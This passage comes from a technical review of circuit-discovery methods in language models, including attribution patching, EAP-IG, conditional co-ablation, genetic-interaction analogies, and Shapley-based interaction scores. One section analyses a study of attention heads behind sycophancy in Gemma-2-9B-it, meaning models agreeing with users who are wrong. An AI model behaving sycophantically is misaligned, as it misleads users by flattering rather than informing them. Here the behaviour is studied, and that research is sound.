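In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) combined EAP with integrated gradients, an older method that averages the gradient along a straight line between two inputs. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on several blends, usually five, of the clean and corrupted prompts' token embeddings and averages the gradients. A connection can then score highly even if its gradient is zero on the clean prompt.

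KL divergence from the intact model always has a zero gradient at the intact model, because the divergence is zero there and can't be negative, which makes that point a minimum. As Syed and colleagues note, ordinary attribution patching therefore gives no information with this measure. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because its blended prompts move the model away from the minimum.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) interpolate the outputs of components instead of the embeddings. Components that depend on each other need separate runs, so the compute required grows with the depth of the model. For learned features, they found that the ordinary one-step estimate was accurate in most of the network but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where averaging gradients along the interpolation improved it.

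The choice of path determines whether redundant components are detected. If $a$ moves from 1 to 0 while $b$ stays at 1, the slope in the OR gate is zero throughout, so its average is zero too. Interpolating one component at a time converges on the exact single-patch result, which is also zero for a redundant component. Only a path that weakens both inputs together can reveal redundant components. Blending embeddings changes the whole network at once, but the components inside it don't move in straight lines, so the gate values of ½ are only a rough guide.

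Hanna and colleagues' results suggest that EAP-IG's advantage over EAP does not come only from approximating single patches better. Its estimates correlated better with the exact patching effects than EAP's did, but were not consistently closer to them. Its circuits for GPT-2 small were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks. On a task where the model must name a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems"), EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 connections, while ranking connections by exact patches did not. Hanna and colleagues caution that this circuit may leave out heads that hurt performance on the task.

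On IOI, however, exact patching did better. With logit difference as the measure, it quickly gave circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6.

### Benchmark standings

EAP first attracted attention by recovering circuits that researchers had identified by hand. Syed and colleagues found that it matched these published circuits better than ACDC, the automated search based on exact patching, on two of three tasks. But its scores were inaccurate estimates of the exact patching effects, explaining only 27% of their variance on the third task, completing documentation for Python code. The published circuits are also an uncertain standard, since whoever found them may have missed components.

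The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by faithfulness instead. It uses each method to build circuits of many sizes and measures how far their faithfulness is from 1. The average gap, called the circuit-model distance, is 0 for a perfect method.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
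| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended embeddings | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, interpolated outputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

EAP-IG with blended embeddings did best on average across all models and tasks. On Qwen, exact patching did much worse than an approximation of it, which is odd. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they had to use fewer prompts for exact patching, and it scores each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many are ablated together. Interaction can't be the whole explanation, because EAP also scores connections alone and does much better. The learned mask, which is trained on many connections at once, didn't do best either.

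EAP-IG was still a standard baseline in 2026. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) calls it one of the leading gradient-based methods and reports a new method with comparable scores across four model families. In that paper, EAP and EAP-IG both score 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small, so this task no longer separates them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) keeps both methods but replaces their gradients with a modified backward pass called RelP. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) improves the step that turns EAP-IG scores into a circuit, partly because some connections score positively on one prompt and negatively on another.

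These rankings depend on how the benchmark tests a circuit. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit discovery, warns that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) asks whether a circuit score can rank the worse of two circuits of the same size above the better one.

### Finding the IOI backup heads

Tests on the backup name movers show how much of the problem comes from the gradient approximation and how much from patching one head at a time. Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the three name movers and checked whether the eight documented backups came near the top. They measured this by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

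| Score | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact single ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP\* (GradDrop only) | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

The version of EAP-IG that interpolates outputs scored 0.581 in the intact model. All the intact-model scores are between 0.58 and 0.67, with exact ablation near the bottom. Better gradients could not have solved this, because the effects they estimate don't identify the backups. None of the eight heads that AtP\* ranked highest was a documented backup.

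In their version of EAP-IG, Gong and colleagues interpolated one attention layer at a time, so they left name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 intact when testing the backup heads in layers 10 and 11. Their result doesn't show how well EAP-IG would do with interpolated embeddings. They also left out the query-key correction, which applies to queries and keys, not to the head outputs they scored.

Ablating the name movers before taking the gradient helps, but the ranking still includes heads that already mattered before the ablation. Subtracting each head's score in the intact model removes them. For AtP\*, this subtraction raises the ROC-AUC from 0.779 to 0.938, nearly the same as conditional co-ablation, which makes the same comparison with exact ablations.

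The subtraction works because a change in a first-order score measures a second-order effect. Ablating $a$ changes the slope with respect to $b$ from 0 to 1 in the OR gate and from 1 to 0 in the AND gate. These differences, +1 and −1, equal the interactions. For ordinary attribution patching with zero ablation, the comparison needs two forward and two backward passes per prompt.

A cross derivative taken in the intact model would also detect a dormant backup whose effect grows as soon as the primary component weakens, but not one that responds only after the primary weakens past a threshold.

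The comparison requires the researcher to know which components to ablate first. Even with a ROC-AUC of 0.938, about eight of the 133 other heads outrank each backup on average.

### Attribution graphs

Another approach is to change the model so that effects add exactly. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLPs with transcoders, which are networks trained to reproduce the MLPs' output through a small number of active features. It then adds error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce, and freezes the attention weights and layer-norm scales at their values on one prompt.

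With these frozen, the path from one feature to the next is linear, so each feature's input is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. Each contribution is the source's activation multiplied by a fixed weight. An attribution graph shows these contributions as connections.

Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph doesn't show how they were computed. In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition heads act mainly by redirecting the name movers' attention, so the graph would show the name being copied but not why the name movers attended to it. The graph also contains only features that are active on the prompt, so it omits any backup that stays inactive until something else fails.

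Redundancy can remain even among the active features, because contributions add in a feature's input but not in its output. Suppose a feature turns on when its input exceeds 1, and two earlier features contribute 2 each. Removing either one leaves the feature on, and removing both turns it off, as in an OR gate. The graph shows two equal contributions but not this redundancy. To find it, a researcher has to apply the threshold to the remaining input or ablate both features together.

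## Pairwise and conditional screens

A researcher who wants to ablate components together must first decide which ones. Yeast geneticists automated their experiments and tested nearly every pair of genes. Testing every pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small takes minutes, but exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical for larger models and larger groups. Conditional co-ablation, the method Gong and colleagues used to search for the IOI backup heads, needs far fewer runs because it starts from heads that the researcher already suspects.

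### Synthetic genetic arrays

Yeast has about 6,000 genes and can survive the loss of any one of about 5,000 of them. A synthetic genetic array screen combines the mutation in one strain, the query, with each of thousands of other mutations. *TheCellMap.org* (Usaj, Tan and colleagues, 2017) describes the main steps.

1. Robots mate the query strain with an array of other mutants on agar plates. Each resulting cell carries both mutations, along with a working copy of each gene.
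2. The cells go through meiosis, which leaves each offspring with a single copy of every gene. Plates on which only double mutants can grow then select the offspring that inherited both mutations.
3. Software measures the size of each colony, which stands in for fitness, and corrects for irrelevant differences, such as those between plates.
4. The software then compares each double mutant's fitness with the multiplicative prediction from the two single mutants.

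For essential genes, which a cell can't lose, the screens use mutants that work poorly at moderate temperatures and fail at high ones.

In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) built more than 23 million yeast double mutants. This is more than yeast's roughly 18 million gene pairs because some genes were present in several mutant versions. About 550,000 pairs were sicker than expected and about 350,000 were healthier.

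Single knockouts had revealed little of this. In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018) note that only about 1,000 yeast genes are essential individually, while about 10,000 pairs of dispensable genes are lethal to lose together. They estimate that a minimal yeast genome would need more than 70% of the genes to account for pairwise interactions, and perhaps nearly all of them to account for three-way interactions as well. A circuit that contains only the attention heads that matter individually could be too small for the same reason.

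### Grouping genes by their interaction profiles

A gene's interaction profile is the list of its interactions with every other gene. Comparing profiles can link genes that do not interact with each other. Suppose a cell needs either pathway A, which requires genes A1 and A2, or pathway B, which requires B1 and B2. Losing both A1 and A2 is harmless because pathway B still works, so a test of that pair finds no interaction. But losing either A1 or A2 together with either B1 or B2 is lethal. A1 and A2 therefore have the same profile, because pathway A needs both of them.

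Usaj and colleagues describe how the yeast map uses this. They compute the correlation between every two profiles and link two genes if their correlation is at least 0.2. The resulting network has 4,418 genes and 34,468 links. Its tightest clusters correspond to protein complexes and pathways. These combine into larger clusters for biological processes, which combine into still larger ones for compartments of the cell. The clusters match groupings that biologists had established by other means, even though the calculation uses only colony sizes. They also give clues to the functions of unfamiliar genes. For example, the uncharacterised gene *FYV8* falls among genes for building the cell wall and for folding proteins and attaching sugars to them.

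Individual interactions are less reliable guides to shared function. Mutants missing two genes from the same nonessential complex are often healthier than expected, because losing the first gene already disables the complex. But most gene pairs that show this effect have no close functional relationship.

About 20% of the tested genes have profiles too weak to place them in a meaningful part of the map (Yeung, Sahin and Andrews, 2022, *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast*). Colony size may be too crude a measure for these genes. When researchers measured DNA damage instead, they found about 50% more interaction partners for *SGS1*.

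Using robots to mate strains does not work for human cells. Peters (2020), in *mSphere of Influence*, points to CRISPR interference, which represses chosen genes instead of deleting them and can test many pairs in one pooled culture. Researchers have used it to map interactions in mammalian cells. Another approach starts from the yeast data. *Humanized yeast genetic interaction mapping predicts synthetic lethal interactions of FBXW7* replaces yeast genes with their human counterparts and obtains 10,419 candidate synthetic lethal pairs among 1,009 human genes.

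### Triple mutants

Kuzmin and colleagues looked for three-way interactions by crossing query strains that carried two mutations with an array of 1,182 mutants chosen to represent the rest of the genome. They also crossed strains carrying each query mutation alone with the same array, to measure the pairwise interactions that have to be subtracted.

Of the 195,666 triple mutants screened, 3,196 were sicker than expected from the single and double mutants. The researchers estimate that their screen missed about 40% of the true interactions and that about 20% of those it reported are false. They used the disputed chimeric formula. In about two thirds of cases, the third mutation made an existing pairwise interaction worse. The remaining cases linked genes that the pairwise screens had not connected.

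One query combined *MDY2* and *MTC1*, two genes involved in moving material between compartments of the cell. The double mutant interacted with a much wider range of genes than either single mutant, including several for copying and repairing DNA. Kuzmin and colleagues then found that the double mutant was unusually sensitive to hydroxyurea, a drug that interferes with DNA replication.

Three-way interactions were about a third as common per combination as pairwise ones, and about 25% weaker. But yeast has 36 billion possible gene triples, 2,000 times as many as pairs, so Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that it has on the order of 100 times as many three-way interactions as pairwise ones. Nobody can test every triple, but the pairwise map helps researchers choose which to test. The best predictor of how many three-way interactions a query pair would have was the similarity of its two genes'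 profiles, with a correlation of 0.41.

### Pairs and triples of attention heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) likened ablating one head at a time to a genetic knockout experiment. The equivalent of the yeast map would require ablating every pair of heads. A model with $n$ heads has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triples. The times below extrapolate from the speed that Gong and colleagues report for single ablations, using one GPU and 48 prompts.

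| Model | Heads | Pairs | Time | Triples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 | 3.5 minutes | 487,344 | 2.7 hours |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 523,776 | 26 hours | 178,433,024 | 1 year |

Testing all pairs and triples of heads in GPT-2 small is therefore easily feasible. But the model's MLPs have 36,864 neurons, which form about 679 million pairs. Testing these would take over five months at the same speed per ablation.

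Running more tests also produces more false positives. If none of the 10,296 pairs of heads interacted, a 5% significance threshold would still flag about 515 of them. Even a complete pairwise screen would miss a three-way OR gate.

### Conditional co-ablation

Conditional co-ablation resembles a screen with a single query strain. The researcher chooses a set of heads $S$, such as the three name movers, and proceeds as follows.

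1. Ablate each remaining head $u$ alone and record the change in the logits, $d_u$.
2. Ablate the whole set $S$.
3. Ablate $S$ together with each remaining head, and record the further change that the extra head causes, $d_{u|S}$.
4. Rank the heads by how much the size of their effect has grown.

With the name movers as the set, GPT-2 small has 141 other heads, so the procedure takes 284 runs per prompt, including one of the intact model and one with only the name movers ablated. The score is

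$$\text{growth}(u) = Q(d_{u|S}) - Q(d_u), \qquad Q(d) = \text{mean over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(d_i - \bar d)^2,$$

where $d_i$ is the change in token $i$'s logit, $p_i$ is that token's probability in the intact model, and $\bar d = \sum_i p_i d_i$. So $Q$ is the variance of the logit changes, with likely tokens counting for more. Subtracting the mean removes changes that shift every logit equally and leave the probabilities unchanged. If two tokens are equally likely and an ablation lowers one logit by 1, $Q$ is 0.25. If it lowers that logit by 2, $Q$ is 1. A head whose effect doubles in this way has a growth of 0.75.

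To prove that scores from the intact model can't always do this job, Gong and colleagues add a head to their toy model of a dormant backup. The added head is as active as the backup but has no influence on the output. In the intact model, the two heads have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so any score based on these must rank them equally, and only the ablations in step 3 distinguish them.

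The proof does not cover comparisons between heads, and one such comparison works nearly as well as conditional co-ablation in the IOI circuit. It ranks heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers in the intact model, and gives a ROC-AUC of 0.93 for the documented backups. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the correct name gives 0.96, but this requires knowing what name movers do. Backups can attend to names even if they do not copy them as the name movers do.

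### What the growth adds up

The change in a head's effect has a simple relation to the interactions defined earlier:

$$d_{u|S} - d_u = \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subseteq S} I(R \cup \{u\}).$$

The quantity $d_{u|S}$ is the joint effect of $S$ and $u$ minus the joint effect of $S$. A set's joint effect is the sum of its members' single effects and all the interactions among them. Terms that do not involve $u$ appear in both sums and cancel, leaving $u$'s single effect plus every interaction between $u$ and one or more members of $S$. When $S$ is the three name movers, there are three pairwise interactions, three three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. Conditional co-ablation measures only their total.

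The total interaction doesn't show which name mover a backup compensates for, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel within it. Including higher-order interactions improved the ranking of the IOI heads only slightly, from a ROC-AUC of 0.927 for the pairwise sum to 0.941 for the full total. The practical advantage of the total was that it needed about half as many runs as the pairwise sum.

The identity applies to the change in the head's effect, but the score is the change in that effect's size. Writing $\Delta$ for $d_{u|S} - d_u$,

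$$Q(d_{u|S}) - Q(d_u) = Q(\Delta) + 2\langle d_u, \Delta\rangle,$$

where the last term is positive if the change reinforces the head's original effect and negative if it opposes it. For a dormant backup, $d_u$ is zero and the score is simply the size of the total interaction. For a head that stops suppressing the right answer, the score can be negative. Negative name mover 10.7, for example, went from an effect of −1.25 to +0.27 in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, so its squared effect fell from 1.56 to 0.07. Gong and colleagues' score uses all the logits, so the exact result may differ, but a ranking by growth will tend to miss heads like 10.7. Ranking by $Q(\Delta)$ would catch them and would need no extra runs.

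### Tests on the IOI circuit

The ROC-AUC of 0.941 summarises the whole ranking. Four of the eight documented backups rank in the top eight heads, and six rank in the top 20. All the backups are in the last three layers, so a method that favoured late heads would also do well. However, conditional co-ablation still scores 0.909 when it ranks only the heads in those layers. Dividing the two sizes instead of subtracting them places all eight backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues prefer subtraction because it keeps the link to the interactions and avoids dividing by effects near zero.

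They also checked whether removing any three important heads would reveal the same backups. From 5,000 random trios, they selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage done, size of effect on the output, and depth in the network. With these as the starting set, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.40, below the 0.5 of a random ranking, while the S-Inhibition heads gave 0.69.

The starting set does not have to be complete. A set with only one name mover still gave a score of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm than leaving out relevant ones, and adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.74.

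Gong and colleagues next tested whether the top eight heads complete the circuit. Ablating the name movers should change a complete circuit's logit difference as much as it changes the full model's. They define incompleteness as the difference between these two changes. In a second test, they ablated the name movers and eight selected heads in the full model, then compared the logit difference on each prompt with the result of ablating the name movers and the documented backups.

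| Eight heads selected by | Incompleteness after adding them | Distance from the documented knockout |
|---|---|---|
| No heads added | 0.47 | |
| Published backup labels | 0.30 | 0 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Size of effect after the name movers are ablated | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Activity that follows the name movers' | 0.40 | 1.79 |
| AtP\* (GradDrop only) | 0.31 | 2.70 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 1.24 |

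Conditional co-ablation halves the incompleteness, but choosing heads with large effects after the ablation reduces it further, even though only one of those eight heads is a documented backup. Gong and colleagues therefore treat the knockout comparison as the test of whether a method has found the right heads. Conditional co-ablation comes closest on that test, at 0.99 logits away, but random heads are only 0.25 logits further. Ablating the name movers and the documented backups lowers the logit difference by 1.30 in total, so 0.99 is a large distance. The strongest evidence for conditional co-ablation is still that it recovers the backup labels, and fails to recover them from the wrong starting sets.

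### Other models

No other model has a published list of backup heads, so Gong and colleagues had to test other models indirectly. They ran eight models from six families, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on random token sequences that repeat once. The starting set was each model's four strongest induction heads. They ablated this set together with the ten heads that each method ranked highest, and divided the damage by the damage from ablating the set with ten random heads instead.

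Ablating the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than ablating random ones in all eight models. The ratio of the two ranged from 1.9 in Pythia-160M to 22.5 in Qwen, with an average of 6.7 across the model families. But AtP\*, calculated on the intact model, averaged 6.9, and ordinary attribution patching averaged 6.6. The test also counts damage that ablating the added heads would do by itself, so a method can score well by finding any important head, whether or not it is a backup. The result is therefore weak evidence that conditional co-ablation finds backups in these models.

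In a more specific test on GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues compared each head's growth score with its contribution to self-repair. To measure that contribution, they ablated a starting set of heads, then held one head at a time at its output from the intact model and measured the further loss. The starting sets were the name movers, the S-Inhibition heads, the induction heads and the duplicate-token heads, each tested with three kinds of prompt. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

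The method also requires the researcher to supply the starting set. In an unfamiliar model, the researcher could start with each head in turn, but that is the full pairwise screen, and it could miss a backup that responds only when several heads are removed. After finding some backups, the researcher can add them to the set and search again, reusing the measurements from the intact model.

### Six pairs of heads in a study of sycophancy

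Researchers outside the IOI literature have also begun to ablate pairs of heads, though usually only a few pairs. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. They used personas to induce three forms of it in Gemma-2-9B-it: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. They examined 96 heads, which form 4,560 pairs, and report joint ablations for six pairs, all under the warmth persona. The effects below are KL divergences from the intact model.

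| Heads | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 |

Jain and colleagues call the first three pairs synergistic and the last three redundant, and describe the heads in the redundant pairs as backups for each other. But if two heads were backups, ablating both would have a larger effect than the sum of their single effects. In each of the last three pairs, the joint effect is less than half the sum, and so smaller than the larger single effect. Ablating the head with the smaller effect therefore partly undoes the change caused by ablating the other.

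All six results could arise without any interaction in the logits, because KL divergence grows with the square of small logit changes. If two ablations have divergences $k_1$ and $k_2$ and their effects on the logits simply add, the joint divergence can lie anywhere between $(\sqrt{k_1}-\sqrt{k_2})^2$ and $(\sqrt{k_1}+\sqrt{k_2})^2$. It is near the top of this range if the ablations push the logits in the same direction and near the bottom if they push in opposite directions. When $k_1$ and $k_2$ are equal, the ratio of joint effect to sum can be anything from 0 to 2. These heads have fairly similar single effects, and all six ratios fall within the range. Computing the interactions from the logits before measuring their size, as Gong and colleagues do, would show whether any of the pairs interact.

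### Grouping heads as geneticists group genes

Researchers have often grouped attention heads, but mostly by what the heads attend to. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) used attention weights to measure the distance between every pair of heads in the language model BERT, and found several clear clusters. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) sorted the heads of two protein models into three groups, using features such as how much a head's attention depends on relative position. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) correlated the heads' profiles and clustered the heads by the result, much as the yeast map does, but its profiles describe attention rather than interactions.

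*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) comes closer to measuring interactions. It ranks heads by how much their activity carries information jointly rather than in duplicate. Disrupting the quarter of heads with the most joint information damaged performance much more than disrupting random heads. However, the ranking is based on observed activity, not ablation.

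The closest published example of an interaction profile for heads seems to be a chart by Gong and colleagues. It shows the size of the interaction between every two heads in the IOI circuit, and the name movers and their backups form a block of strong interactions. But the chart arranges the heads by roles that were already known, and it omits the sign of each interaction. No published study seems to correlate the rows of such a table to discover the groups.

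The IOI measurements suggest that it is worth trying. All nine heads that detect the repeated name have negative interactions with the S-Inhibition heads, while both negative name movers have positive ones, so even this small part of a profile separates the two groups. Correlation also ignores a profile's overall size, so it could match a weak head such as 2.2 with a strong one such as 5.5. GPT-2 small is small enough to make the computation practical.

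Choosing which prompts to use is harder. Colony growth depends on most of what a yeast cell does, and Yeung and colleagues report that the yeast map changes little across growth conditions. The logit difference on IOI prompts measures performance on one narrow task, so profiles based on it would group heads only by their role in that task. Prediction loss on varied text would be closer to colony growth, but the curvature of the loss would itself produce some of the measured interactions.

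## Sampling many subsets: Shapley values and models with interaction terms

Testing components in pairs misses redundancy among three or more, and GPT-2 small has $2^{144}$ subsets of heads, far too many to test. With a small enough group, though, a researcher can ablate every subset. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this for six MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model continue the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. They found the group by using gradients to pick the most influential neurons on ten million prompts, linking neurons that kept appearing together, and splitting the resulting graph into communities.

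The six neurons are in six different layers, so the table names each one by its layer. Shilov and colleagues ablated all the other MLP neurons in those layers except four that matter on a large share of all prompts. They then ran all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts and measured the KL divergence from the intact model. The last column comes from an additive calculation explained below.

| Neurons kept | Measured KL divergence | Additive votes |
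|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| All but 14 | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.07 |
| All but 14 and 5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| All but 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| 14 and 5 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| None | 4.56 | 4.57 |

The layer 14 neuron restores most of the behaviour by itself, yet removing it, or any other single neuron, from the full group changes almost nothing. Removing neurons 14 and 5 together raises the divergence by 0.59, so nearly all of their joint effect comes from their interaction.

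Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, and addition alone could produce it. Suppose that each neuron adds a fixed amount to the logit advantage of words that start with a vowel. The advantage is −4.5 without the six neurons. Neurons 14, 5 and 12 add 4.6, 4.4 and 2.1, and the other three add 2.5 together. If the intact model gives nearly all its probability to such words, an advantage of $d$ produces a divergence of about $\ln(1+e^{-d})$, plus the 0.06 that remains with all six neurons present. This calculation fits the eight measurements closely, but it has six adjustable numbers, so the fit is only weak evidence that the votes add. It does show that the divergences don't require any interaction in the logits. The votes may total far more than is needed, so the divergence stays flat until the surplus is gone.

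Other communities are less redundant. In a community of seven neurons that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Averaging over orders of removal

Each additional component doubles the number of subsets, so 20 components already need more than a million runs. The Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a group's reward among its members, reduces all these measurements to one number per component. Remove the components one at a time in some order, and record the extra damage from each removal. A component's Shapley value is its average extra damage over all possible orders:

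$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[E(S \cup \{i\}) - E(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ components. In any single order the extra damages add up to the effect of removing everything, so the Shapley values do too. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, list three further properties. A component that never changes the measure gets zero, two interchangeable components get equal values, and the values for a sum of two measures are the sums of the separate values. No other way of dividing the total has all these properties.

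In a two-input OR gate with both inputs on, removing the first input leaves the output unchanged, and removing the second drops it from 1 to 0. Each input is removed second in half the possible orders, so its Shapley value is ½. In an AND gate, the first removal causes the whole drop, and each input again gets ½. The Shapley value therefore corrects the zero that single ablations give to redundant components, but it doesn't distinguish redundancy from joint necessity, or either of them from two independent components worth ½ each.

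The reason is clearer when the value is written in terms of interactions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}.$$

The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members and adds each share to that member's single effect. Each component therefore gets $0 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ for OR and $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ for AND. In the IOI circuit, the name movers have an effect of 0.28 logits, the backups 0.30, and both groups together 1.30. Treating each group as one component gives Shapley values of 0.64 for the name movers and 0.66 for the backups. These values credit the backups properly but don't show that they are backups.

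Large interactions can also make Shapley values misleading. Ablating row r161 of SmolLM2 raises the loss by 287.2%, but ablating both r161 and r749 raises it by only 2.1%. Computed over just these two rows, the Shapley values are +143.6 percentage points for r161 and −141.5 for r749. A reader might conclude from the negative value that r749 harms the intact model, but ablating r749 alone slightly raises the loss.

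### Interaction indices

An interaction index gives groups of components their own scores. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for several indices, which differ in how they treat interactions larger than the groups they score. The Shapley interaction index averages a pair's interaction over backgrounds, with weights like those of the Shapley value. The Shapley-Taylor index, when limited to pairs, leaves single effects unchanged and divides each larger interaction equally among the pairs inside it. The scores below are for three-input gates, measured from the intact state.

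| Score | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of each input | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Shapley interaction of each pair | +½ | −½ |
| Shapley-Taylor, each input | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, each pair | +⅓ | −⅔ |

Both indices distinguish the gates. The Shapley-Taylor scores also add up to the joint effect of 1, and they still reflect that removing one input of the OR gate does nothing.

Measuring pairwise interactions requires a score for every pair of components instead of one for every component. Each pair's score is a difference of differences, so it needs more data for the same precision.

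### Neuron Shapley and earlier lesion studies

Neuroscientists had the same problem with brain lesions. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which computes contributions and interactions from experiments that disable several elements at once. They tested it on a model of a neural system and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated brain regions. *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* (2004) applied this kind of analysis to spatial attention in cats. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extended the method to modern networks, computing each unit's contribution to every pixel, token or logit of the output.

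Ghorbani and Zou applied the Shapley value to Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters (units that look for one pattern across an image). They estimated the values by sampling random orders, with three ways of saving computation or limiting damage:

- They replaced a removed filter's output with its mean instead of zero.
- They stopped following an order once the network's performance fell below a threshold at which they considered it dead.
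- They stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100.

In a smaller network, the third step reduced the number of samples for most filters from about 100,000 to under 10,000. Removing the ten highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3 lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect.

The second step points to a weakness of the Shapley value in large networks. Suppose that a network always fails once a tenth of its components have been removed. Removing a component that is necessary by itself then makes a difference only if it comes in the first tenth of the order, so the component gets 10% of its effect as credit. Removing a redundant pair makes a difference only if both members come in the first tenth, which happens in about 1% of orders, so each member gets 0.5% of the pair's effect.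 The Shapley value therefore no longer treats OR and AND gates equally, and redundant components again score close to zero. This would happen even without truncating the orders, because truncation only skips runs in which the network has already failed.

### Fitting a model to random ablations

Another approach is to ablate random combinations of components and fit a regression model that predicts the damage. An additive model has one coefficient per component. A pairwise model adds a coefficient for every pair, which contributes only when both components are ablated. The researcher then checks the predictions on combinations not used in the fitting.

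How much interaction terms improve the predictions matters more than whether the additive model does well by itself. An additive model can predict fairly well even when the components do nothing except interact. Fitted to all four states of a two-input OR gate, an additive model has coefficients of ½ and ½ and explains two thirds of the variance. For a three-input OR gate, an additive model explains 43% and a pairwise model 86%. The percentages are the same for AND gates.

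*Structure is not mechanism* made this comparison for ten rows of weights in DNABERT-2, including the strongly interacting pair described earlier. The researchers measured 118 combinations of rows, using 78 to fit the coefficients, 20 to choose how strongly to penalise large coefficients, and 20 to test the predictions. Under full ablation, the additive model explained 58.1% of the variance in the test combinations. Adding the 45 pairwise terms raised this to 79.0% and reduced the average absolute error by 24%.

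The researchers also divided the same measurements at random in 100 other ways, and the pairwise model had the smaller error every time. The share of variance it explained was less stable, falling between 49% and 88% in 95% of the divisions. The best penalty also varied widely, so the individual coefficients are less reliable than the comparison between the models.

The pairwise model had explained 89% at half strength, so something about full ablation makes the damage harder to predict from pairs. Interactions among three or more rows could be responsible, or the network may break down in a way that has little to do with its normal operation. A model with all 120 three-way terms would have more coefficients than there were measurements. But ten rows have only 1,024 subsets, so measuring them all would take about nine times as many runs and would show how much of the unexplained damage comes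 from interactions of each order.

### Searching for a few large interactions

For 100 components there are about 79 million possible interactions of up to five components, far too many for an ordinary regression. The interactions can still be recovered if nearly all of them are negligible, an assumption called sparsity. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) assume sparsity and also that the large interactions involve few components. They work with Walsh-Hadamard coefficients, the averaged interactions from earlier, which they call Fourier coefficients.

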